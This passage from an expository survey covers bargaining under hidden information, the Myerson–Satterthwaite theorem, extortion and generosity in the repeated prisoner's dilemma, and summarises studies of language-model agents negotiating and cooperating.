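| Llama 4 Scout, free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout, fixed format | 100% | 83.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, format and checks | 100% | 82.8% |

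The models nearly always agreed, but in free conversation they gained little more than they would have from an even split. One agreement the researchers read by hand gave an agent 60 units of A and 40 of B. With the basic values, if that agent is the one that prefers A, the deal is worth 160 to each side, 40 less than each could have had. The format helped the larger model find better trades, while the checks mainly made results less variable.

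Rubinstein's formula can't predict the split here because the agents lost nothing by delaying, but efficiency is still a fair test. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training models to be agreeable may encourage early concessions, though they didn't test this. They measured joint efficiency and not each side's payoff, so we can't tell from the figures whether one agent took advantage of the other. In the even-split and 60/40 examples, neither agent did, since both got the same amount and both got less than they could have.

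## Haggling when neither side knows the other's limit

Rubinstein's players settle at once because each knows what a deal is worth to the other. Most buyers and sellers don't know this. A seller doesn't reveal its reservation value, the lowest price it would accept, and a buyer doesn't reveal the highest price it would pay. The seller then has a reason to overstate its limit and the buyer to understate its own, which sometimes prevents a deal that both wanted.

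### Why both sides shade their offers

Suppose a motorcycle is worth v to a buyer and c to its owner. Each figure is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and neither party knows the other's. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) analysed a simple way to trade, in which the buyer writes down a bid while the seller writes down an asking price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade halfway between the two prices; otherwise there is no deal.

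If both sides wrote down their true values, they would trade whenever v exceeds c and split the gain evenly. But honesty isn't a best response to an honest opponent. Suppose a buyer with a value of $600 faces a seller who always asks for c. A bid of $600 leads to a trade 60% of the time, with an average gain of $150, so the buyer makes $90 per encounter. A bid of $400 leads to a trade only 40% of the time, but the average gain is $300, so the buyer makes $120 per encounter. Economists use the term "shading" for bidding below one's value or asking above it.

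In equilibrium both sides shade. With money measured in thousands of dollars, so that v and c lie between 0 and 1, the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4. The buyer's half of this works as follows:

1. The seller's asking prices spread evenly between 1/4 (when c is 0) and 11/12 (when c is 1).
2. If the buyer raises its bid b by a cent, it wins a few more deals, each worth v − b. It also pays half a cent more in every deal it would have made anyway, which are those with asking prices between 1/4 and b.
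3. At the best bid the two effects cancel, so v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12.

The seller faces bids spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4, and the same reasoning gives its asking price. The bid reaches the asking price only if v − c is at least 1/4, or $250.

| Buyer's value | Seller's value | Bid | Asking price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | $300 | $683 | $450 | Trade at $567 |
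| $800 | $500 | $617 | $583 | Trade at $600 |
| $700 | $460 | $550 | $557 | No deal, $240 lost |
| $600 | $500 | $483 | $583 | No deal, $100 lost |

Averaged over all possible pairs, the equilibrium produces gains of 9/64, or $140.63. Trading every time v exceeds c would produce 1/6, or $166.67. More than four in ten of the worthwhile deals fail, but they are the least valuable ones, so only about 16% of the possible gains are lost. These deals fail even though each side makes the best offer it can, given how the other side bids.

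### Why no other rules avoid the loss

The parties could try to fix this with a different procedure, such as bargaining over more rounds or telling a mediator their values in confidence. Game theorists call any such set of rules a mechanism. It determines whether the parties trade and who pays what, based on what they do or report.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none of them works. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one indivisible object. The two values are independent of each other and each is hidden from the other side, either party might turn out to value the object more, and both care about money in proportion to its amount. No mechanism can then meet four conditions together:

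- The parties trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.
- Reporting one's true value is a best response to an honest opponent (incentive compatibility).
- Nobody expects to lose by taking part, whatever their value (individual rationality).
- No outsider has to put money in.

The second condition does not exclude ordinary haggling, in which nobody reports a value, because a mediator could reproduce any equilibrium of any haggling procedure. The mediator would ask each party for its value and then play that party's equilibrium strategy on its behalf, and neither party would gain by lying. So if no honest-report mechanism is efficient, no form of haggling has an efficient equilibrium either.

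The reason, according to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, is that each party must receive a rent that depends on its private value, and the gains from trade don't cover both rents. In the motorcycle example, an efficient mechanism lets a buyer with a value of $600 trade 60% of the time. A buyer with a value of $601 could pretend to be that buyer and get the same deals at the same prices, but each deal would be worth a dollar more to it. To keep it honest, the mechanism has to give it at least 60 cents more on average than the $600 buyer gets. Adding up these steps from zero, with values in thousands of dollars, shows that a buyer with value v must expect at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same argument gives sellers 1/6. The rents come to $333.33 per pair, but trading creates only $166.67, so an outsider would have to contribute the other half.

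This accounting also shows how much of the surplus a mechanism can save. Letting a buyer with value v trade with a seller with value c raises the rent of every buyer above v, a fraction 1 − v of them, and of every seller below c, a fraction c. So a deal worth g = v − c brings in g and adds 1 − g to the rents. A mechanism can therefore break even only if its deals are worth at least $500 on average. If every worthwhile deal went ahead, the average would be $333. The sealed-offer equilibrium blocks all deals worth less than $250, which raises the average to exactly $500. It saves 84% of the surplus, the most any mechanism can save in this example.

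Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, note that the conflict disappears if an outsider fixes the price and efficiency requires only the trades that both sides would accept at that price. (A fixed price of $500 for the motorcycle yields $125 on average, 75% of the possible gains.) They show that the conflict returns when there are several units or several kinds of goods. *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a textbook chapter, adds that the impossibility result can also fail when the two values are correlated or when the parties can trade any quantity.

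Smarter agents wouldn't capture more of the gains from trade, because the theorem already assumes ideal agents, but less than ideal ones might. Two agents that honestly reveal their limits capture all the gains, since they trade whenever the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c. But a pair that captures more than 84% can't be in equilibrium, so at least one of the agents could earn more by changing its strategy. A very high rate of agreement can therefore be a sign that an agent is easy to exploit.

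### Five language models with hidden limits

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, by Dirk Bergemann and colleagues, put five models from 2025 in this position. Each model bought from and sold to every model, itself included, over the same 600 goods, for 15,000 negotiations in all. The seller posted a price, and the two then alternated for up to ten rounds, exchanging messages alongside binding offers. For 400 of the goods, the buyer's limit was above the seller's. For the other 200, no price could suit both, and the agents had to find out which case they were in. Where a deal was possible, the results were:

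| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Deals reached as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Deals reached as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | about 94% | 49.6% | about 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

In the sealed-offer game, a party that moves its offers further from its true limit loses more deals. In haggling, however, o3 took the largest share and also closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own minimum, while the others opened at about twice theirs, but it then made the fastest concessions of any seller. Haggling allows this because a seller can lower its asking price until the particular buyer accepts, whereas a sealed price is final. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than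 any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and ended up with both the smallest share and the fewest deals. This is a correlation across only five models, so it doesn't prove that tough bargaining caused the good results.

A different danger appeared with the 200 goods for which no price was acceptable to both sides. When o3 was the buyer, its opponents sold below their own minimum 5.0% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for any other buyer. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. These sellers would have been better off walking away.

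### What training changed

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small open models, the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. They then bargained against GPT-4.1 in reinforcement learning, with a reward that included the share of the surplus they won.

The two training stages had opposite effects. Against GPT-4.1, imitation raised the smaller model's share as a buyer from 22.4% to 40.8%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 20.4%. The larger model reached a deal as a seller 97.3% of the time before training, 49.3% after imitation and 99.0% after reinforcement learning.

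A seller choosing between versions needs to consider both the share and the rate of agreement. Multiplying them gives a rough figure for how much of the available surplus a model collected. Imitation raised this figure from 12% to 28% for the smaller model as a buyer, because the untrained version was so poor that training increased both its share and its rate of agreement. For the larger model as a seller, the figure was 38% before training. After imitation it can't have been above 34%, since the trained sellers' shares lay between 51% and 68% across price levels and they reached a deal only half the time. After reinforcement learning it was about 40%. The second stage therefore left this seller better off, even though it gave up the larger shares gained through imitation.

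Bergemann and colleagues point out a flaw in the reward. Its surplus part was zero both when a model walked away and when it accepted a loss, so the model had little reason to choose one over the other. When no worthwhile deal existed, the smaller model, acting as seller, still accepted a deal 4.0% of the time before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4.0% again after reinforcement learning. The rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5% against o3-mini, which the model hadn't faced in training. The researchers suggest an explicit penalty for selling below the limit but have not yet tried it.

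### The same total from different offers

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people with programs in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player privately values every other colour at between 10 cents and a dollar. Each player makes three proposals to swap chips of one colour for chips of another, which the other two players accept or refuse. The 216 human participants each played two of the 144 games and could keep what they gained in one of them. The researchers then ran games from the same starting positions with language models and with Bayesian agents they had written for the game.

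A Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values its opponents might have, with a probability for each. After every acceptance or refusal, it deletes the values that don't fit that response. It proposes whichever trade has the highest expected gain, and when it receives an offer, it accepts any trade that leaves it better off.

The figures below are for the three-colour version. They compare total gains with the most that a planner who knew every value could have achieved without leaving anyone worse off.

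| Players | Share of possible gains | Proposer's average gain per accepted trade | Chips given per chip received |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

People and GPT-4o did about equally well overall but traded differently. People tended to swap chips one for one. GPT-4o gave away nearly two chips for each one it got and kept much less of the gain from its own proposals than people did. When everyone in the group trades this way, it doesn't lower a player's average gain, because each player also receives generous offers. Qian and colleagues warn that tougher opponents could exploit such a model. That seems likely, but they didn't observe it, because every group contained only one kind of player.

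The same caution applies to the Bayesian agents' 80%. They are greedy when they propose and undemanding when they respond, and they assume everyone else responds the same way. That assumption always holds when they play copies of themselves, but it would fail against people who turn down unfair offers, which might leave the agents worse off. The language models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

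### Whether models give their secrets away

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied how agents use private information as well as the deals they reach. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it at $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (80 units on average) or low (40). The two negotiate a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 such negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They compared the 2,160 in their main experiment with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends subgame perfection to hidden information by also requiring players to update their beliefs sensibly after each offer.

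The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible profit. Only one side has private information here and the quantity can vary, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, and the equilibrium achieves practically all of the profit. The equilibrium takes 1.25 rounds on average, while the models took 2.98. After discounting for delay, the models kept 66.2% of the possible profit and the equilibrium 96.4%.

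The weakest model from each company accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations on average, compared with 0.6% for the middle models and none for the best. Capability predicted who got the larger share less reliably. In Project Deal, an office market run by Anthropic, stronger agents got better terms, and Liang and Xu found the same between two OpenAI models. But the pattern did not hold across companies. Alibaba's most capable model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to the best models from the other two companies.

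A buyer with high demand should want to hide it, since a seller who knows about it can charge more. A buyer with low demand wants the seller to know. Liang and Xu had another language model classify what buyers revealed in each message:

| What the buyer's message did | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfully stated or implied its demand | 48.2% | 52.1% |
| Avoided the subject | 47.8% | 46.5% |
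| Posed as the other type | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The differences run in the predicted direction but are small. About half the time, high-demand buyers revealed that their demand was high, which could only raise their price. They stated their demand outright in 27.2% of messages, compared with 21.3% for low-demand buyers. The model sellers in Shah and colleagues' house sales also disclosed information they had reason to withhold.

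More capable models hid their private information somewhat better. When the classifier also read the buyers' private reasoning, it judged that the best models were posing as the other type in 11.1% of turns and the weakest in 4.5%. In theory, an impatient buyer has more reason to hide high demand, but the most impatient high-demand buyers hid it least. No human checked these labels, so the comparisons between groups are more trustworthy than the percentages.

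### Could honest agents simply disclose their values?

If secrecy destroys good deals, one obvious reply is to build agents that don't keep secrets. Suppose the motorcycle's buyer and seller each have an agent that states its principal's true value, and the two agents trade at the midpoint whenever they can. This is the sealed-offer game again, with honesty as an instruction. The table shows what each side earns on average, before either knows its own value:

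| | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | $83.33 | $83.33 | $166.67 |
| Seller honest, buyer shades as much as pays | $111.11 | $37.04 | $148.15 |
| Both shade, in equilibrium | $70.31 | $70.31 | $140.63 |

Both sides do better when both are honest than when both shade, but each does better still by shading against an honest opponent, whose earnings then fall by more than half. An agent that discloses its limit to everyone therefore lets agents that shade gain at its expense. An unverified promise to be honest changes nothing, because a shading agent would make the same promise.

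Liang and Xu found a similar result for patience. They told both agents each side's discount factor, then tested the effect of misstating it. For sellers whose true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more when the prompts gave it as 0.9. The seller's own agent also acted on the false figure, so the gain may have come as much from its tougher bargaining as from misleading the buyer.

Suppose instead that both sides can prove their values and must disclose them before splitting the gain evenly. The theorem no longer applies, because nobody can lie, but some buyers and sellers would still prefer to haggle. A buyer with a value of $600 expects to gain $90 from disclosure and $61 from haggling, while a buyer with a value of $1,000 expects $250 and $281. Buyers break even at about $854, so the 15% of buyers with the highest values would refuse this arrangement, as would sellers with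 values below about $146.

A seller who knows that buyers can easily prove their limits can also take a refusal to mean that the buyer's limit is high, and hold out for more. Haggling then becomes less attractive, so buyers with limits just above $854 may decide to disclose after all, which makes the remaining refusals stronger evidence of a high limit. This can continue until nearly everyone discloses. It stalls if some buyers have no way to prove their limits, since a buyer might then be refusing for that reason.

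A company that expects to make thousands of purchases, and doesn't yet know what each will be worth, gains about $13 per encounter by committing in advance to mutual disclosure in all of them. Once it learns those values, it would want to back out only on the purchases it cares about most. The commitment has to be mutual. If a buyer proves that its limit is $600, but the seller reveals nothing and can make a final offer, the seller will ask for $600. Agents that can read each other's code could avoid this by disclosing only to programs that disclose in return.

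Proof is the hardest thing to supply. A seller can show invoices for its costs, and a buyer can show a rival's written offer, but often no document records what something is worth to its buyer. An agent could reveal its instructions instead. However, a purchasing manager who would pay $600 can tell the agent that its limit is $400, and the agent will then honestly prove a limit lower than what the manager would pay.

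## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: reciprocity and extortion

Two honest agents in the motorcycle example earn more than two that shade their offers, but either can gain by shading while the other stays honest. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game with this structure. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives player A's payoff first.

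| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is therefore A's best response whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Unlike in the demand game, "play the equilibrium" specifies a single action here, but two players who follow it get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

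In theory, repeating the game a known number of times doesn't lead to cooperation. Both players defect in the last round because there are no later rounds to consider, and backward induction extends this to every earlier one. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that cooperation becomes possible when the players can't tell how many rounds are left.

### How a threat supports cooperation

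Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that the game goes on. (This works just like the discount factor in Rubinstein's model, and δ can reflect impatience as well.) B plays a strategy known as grim trigger, which cooperates until A defects and then defects forever. A can choose between two totals:

- Cooperating throughout earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which is 3/(1 − δ).
- Defecting now earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

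Cooperation yields at least as much as defection when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At δ = 0.25, they are worth 4 and 5.33, so the threat is too weak to deter defection. B's threat is also credible, because defecting is each player's best response once both expect permanent defection.

Tit-for-tat is a milder threat. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A could defect every other round and collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which beats steady cooperation when δ is below 2/3. A more forgiving threat therefore requires a higher δ to sustain cooperation. Sellers who compete on price every day face similar incentives.

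### Many equilibria, some of them very unequal

Threats can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. By the folk theorem, an equilibrium of a repeated game can produce any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by some pattern of play, as long as each player gets more than the other could hold them down to and δ is close enough to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects gets at least 1, so an equilibrium can produce any achievable pair in which both players average more than 1.

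One such pair is 3 and 3. Another is 4 and 1.5, which results if B always cooperates while A alternates between defecting and cooperating. Any departure from this pattern triggers permanent defection, and B accepts the pattern because permanent defection would give it only 1. The arrangement is an equilibrium whenever δ is above 0.85. With mutual defection as the disagreement point, Nash's solution would give both players 3, so A's threat leaves B with half of what it would get under that solution.

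*Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) observes that predictions about repeated games are less clear-cut than those about games played once. Repetition offers a bargaining agent a way out of mutual defection, but the agent must then choose among many equilibria, as in the demand game.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested which strategies do well in the repeated game. He asked game theorists to submit programs and had every program play every other. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won. Axelrod circulated the results and held a second, larger contest, and tit-for-tat won again.

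Tit-for-tat won the tournament without ever outscoring an opponent, which would be impossible in poker. It defects only in reply to a defection, so it can at best tie a match. It won on total points because it and its partners tended to score well together, while more aggressive programs spent many rounds punishing each other.

Tit-for-tat can't recover from mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 per round instead of 3. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* names two strategies that succeeded it as champion, and both deal with this problem. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after a defection. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and changes it after earning 0 or 1. If one of two such players defects by accident, both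 defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. However, once win-stay, lose-shift defects against someone who always cooperates, it keeps defecting because it earns 5 each time.

Reciprocity is harder to apply in a negotiation. Damer (2019), in *Cooperation in Games*, points out that tit-for-tat only works in symmetric games with an identifiable cooperative move. Someone haggling over a motorcycle can't easily tell whether a $50 concession counts as cooperating. Damer gives each agent an "attitude", the weight it puts on the other side's payoff compared with its own. The agent estimates its opponent's attitude from the moves it sees, then adopts a slightly kinder attitude in return. In randomly generated games, agents that did this soon reached cooperative outcomes with each other. But an opponent can gain by looking for moves that appear generous and barely lower its own payoff.

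### How one player can force an unequal split

Tit-for-tat makes the two players' scores come out equal. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player can also unilaterally enforce an unequal relationship between the scores. Researchers had generally assumed that no simple strategy could do this.

The strategy needs only four numbers, A's probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Suppose A wants its average gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be three times B's. Press and Dyson call this an extortion factor of 3. The construction works as follows:

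1. After each round, compare A's probability of cooperating next with what A has just done, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Call the difference the change.
2. In a long game, the changes must average zero. Otherwise A's rate of cooperation would keep rising or falling, which it can't do forever.
3. A makes each change proportional to (A's payoff − 1) − 3 × (B's payoff − 1). That quantity must then average zero as well, so A's average gain is three times B's.

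| Last round | Payoffs to A and B | A's gain minus 3 × B's gain | A's probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only A cooperated | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only B cooperated | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Dividing by 26 just keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1, and any number from 13 up would work too. The argument holds whatever strategy B uses. Press and Dyson instead prove the result using a determinant that A can set to zero, which is why they call these zero-determinant strategies.

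B can still choose how much there is to share:

| B's behaviour | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never cooperates | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A player who cares only about its own score should therefore cooperate in every round. A then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and exploits B in the other 4. Press and Dyson also simulated an opponent that improved its own score in small steps against an extortion factor of 5. In every run, the extortioner reached its maximum score of 3.94, while the opponent ended with 1.59.

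As the factor grows, A's best possible average approaches 4.33, but B's approaches 1, which leaves B almost no reason to cooperate. With a factor of 1, the same construction can produce tit-for-tat. A can also use a version of it to fix B's score at any level between 1 and 3, although A can't fix its own score in this way. B can't escape by remembering more rounds than A does, because against a player who looks back only one round, any strategy with a longer memory earns exactly what some one-round strategy would.

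B's real alternative is to refuse by always defecting, which lowers B's payoff by 0.91 a round and A's by 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to refusing an unfair offer in the ultimatum game. Refusal might persuade an extortioner that is watching B's play to lower its extortion factor, but it achieves nothing against one that has fixed its strategy.

### Where extortion fails

Two extortioners do badly together. If A's gain must be three times B's and B's must be three times A's, both gains must be zero, and each player earns 1. An extortioner also earns only 1 against tit-for-tat, which keeps the two players' scores equal. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), explain that as extortioners spread through an evolving population, they meet each other more often and gain nothing from those encounters. Extortion does better when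 the two players come from separate populations, which would roughly be the case for selling agents that only meet buying agents.

Stewart and Plotkin found strategies that do much better, as they report in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013). Their generous strategies also force a relation between the two scores, but they forgive defection. For example, a player can always cooperate after mutual cooperation, and otherwise cooperate with probability 0.3 if only it cooperated, 0.8 if only the opponent did and 0.2 if both defected. This keeps its own shortfall from 3 at twice its opponent's. It therefore never outscores anyone, but compare what it earns with what the extortioner with a factor of 3 earns:

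| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner earns | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| Generous player earns | 1.40 | 3.00 |

The extortioner beats the generous player by 2.20 to 1.40 when they meet. But against either kind of opponent, the generous player scores more than the extortioner would, so its strategy spreads in a large population. In a population of only one player of each kind, the extortioner comes out ahead. This fits Stewart and Plotkin's result that generous strategies dominate in all but the smallest populations.

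Adami and Hintze reached a similar conclusion about extortion in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012). But they found that extortioners can be stable and still exploit everyone else if they can recognise each other. Such recognition may be easier for software than for animals, particularly if agents can read each other's code.

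The evidence on people is mixed. In 2014 experiments by Christian Hilbe and colleagues, people playing against an extortionate program often refused to cooperate fully. They lost points by refusing, but the program lost more, and generous programs earned more than extortionate ones in the end. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result when the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Once people had time to learn, they cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging above 3. One explanation is that refusing makes sense only as a message, and people saw no point in sending a message to a machine. If so, an extortionate agent might do better by admitting that it is software.

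All of this assumes that the extortioner keeps its strategy fixed while its opponent adapts. *Outlearning extortioners* considers "unbending" strategies, which can steer an extortioner towards fairness. Tit-for-tat illustrates how this might work. An extortioner with a factor of 3 earns 1 against tit-for-tat but could earn 3 by cooperating, so one that learns from its results has an incentive to move towards equal terms.

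### Shaping an opponent that learns

Press and Dyson derived their strategy with algebra, but learning agents can learn a similar one through training, provided they take into account that their opponent is also learning.

Most learning agents don't. Each treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings, and since defection earns more against any fixed move, agents that train independently on the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting. Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018 with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), the method behind some of the agents in Stastny and colleagues' experiments. An ordinary learner A adjusts its own parameters θ₁ to raise its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), taking B's parameters θ₂ as given. A LOLA learner instead raises

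V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the step B is about to take to improve its own payoff. That step depends on how A plays, so A has a reason to play in ways that teach B something useful. When two LOLA agents trained together on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they learned tit-for-tat.

According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), LOLA requires the opponent's learning rule, relies on noisy calculations and looks only one step ahead. A later method, model-free opponent shaping, avoids these problems by treating the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this method to language models, using two copies of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. The copies played games of 20 rounds. One updated its parameters after each game to improve its own score. The other, the shaper, received a running tally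 of outcomes and updated only after every five games, so its reward included the effects of its play on four of its opponent's updates.

They tried this in several games. In Chicken, each player wants to hold firm while the other gives way, and both lose badly if neither gives way. In the stag hunt, both do best by cooperating, but a player who fears the other won't cooperate can choose a safer option.

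| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The opponent in the prisoner's dilemma did worse than a player facing Press and Dyson's extortion. An extorted player still gets more than 1, or it would have no reason to cooperate. Here the opponent averaged 0.10, when it could have had at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held steady long enough to keep its opponent cooperating, and then slowly stopped cooperating almost entirely. This experiment used different payoffs from the ones above, so 3.96 isn't comparable with 3.73.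 In matching pennies, the opponent lost almost every round because it kept adapting instead of mixing heads and tails evenly.

Shaping can also help both sides. In the stag hunt, ordinary learners settled on the worse equilibrium in 90% of runs, while a shaper led its partner to the better one every time. Whether shaping is cooperative or exploitative therefore depends on the game and on what the shaper's designer rewards. The experiment used one very small model choosing between two one-word moves, and the opponent had to be retraining on the same games. A deployed model with fixed parameters isn't vulnerable to this kind of shaping, but a model that a company regularly retrains on its own negotiation records might be.

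### Do language models respond to the future?

For the payoffs used here, theory predicts that threats can sustain cooperation when δ is at least 1/2 but not when it is lower. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments with δ above and below 1/2. Each began with 24 players: two copies of each of ten classic strategies and of each of two language models. In each of five phases, everyone played everyone else, and strategies that scored above average gained copies at the expense of the others. The models' prompts included the payoffs and the chance that a match would end after each round. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

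| Chance of ending | δ | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 80.9% | 63.1% | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 80.2% | 47.3% | 87.1% | 76.8% |
| 75% | 0.25 | – | – | 95.7% | 2.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash played close to the theoretical optimum. When matches were likely to end immediately, it defected almost every time and grew from 2 copies to 16. The other eight survivors played a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and had disappeared by the third phase. In one explanation, it cited the 75% chance of ending but cooperated anyway to build trust. Its average score was nearly as high as Gemini's (2.171 versus 2.207 per move), but it earned that score in the first two phases, when there were still cooperators to play with.

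Readiness to defect had a cost when the future was long. With a 10% chance of ending, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 37.65 points a match against win-stay, lose-shift and only 21.90 against grim trigger, which never forgives an experiment. (Match lengths varied at random, so luck may account for some of the gap.)

In a further tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Claude cooperated again 62.6% of the time in the round after an opponent exploited it, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4o mini and 9.1% for Gemini. Each model started with four copies. Gemini ended with six, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three, so the most forgiving model did not finish last. Each tournament ran only once, so small differences like these are unreliable.

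Older models could be far less forgiving. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Each player earned 8 points for mutual cooperation, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10. Defecting in the nine remaining rounds therefore earned GPT-4 90 points, compared with 72 for forgiving at once, and reduced the program's total from 82 to 10. Since the number of rounds was known and the program never retaliated, this was optimal in the narrow sense of maximizing GPT-4's own score. GPT-4 began to forgive when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. But it didn't adjust when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue, so its defection wasn't a calculated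 response to the game ending soon.

Akata and colleagues also tested a game closer to bargaining, in which two players must pick the same option but prefer different ones. The fair solution is to take turns. GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred against a partner that alternated, so they coordinated only half the time. It predicted its partner's moves correctly from the fifth round on but didn't act on those predictions. It started taking turns once the researchers made it state its prediction before each move. In games with 195 people, this change increased coordination and slightly raised mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

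*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tests the role of the future in another way, by comparing a fixed opponent with one that changes between rounds. Reciprocity should work better with a fixed opponent, and people did cooperate more with one. The five open models, taken together, cooperated slightly less with a fixed opponent than with a changing one. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated almost all the time in both conditions, Llama mostly cooperated more than people did, and Phi cooperated least. High cooperation in these models therefore seems to be more of a default than a response to repeated play.

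### Cooperative habits and tough bargaining

Several studies have found that language models cooperate readily. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people had in earlier experiments. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) asked four newer models from three companies to describe complete strategies in words, which the researchers turned into programs. It found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Models that tend to cooperate can still win. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered language models in a tournament against classic strategies and found that they won more often, and by larger margins, as the number of rounds increased.

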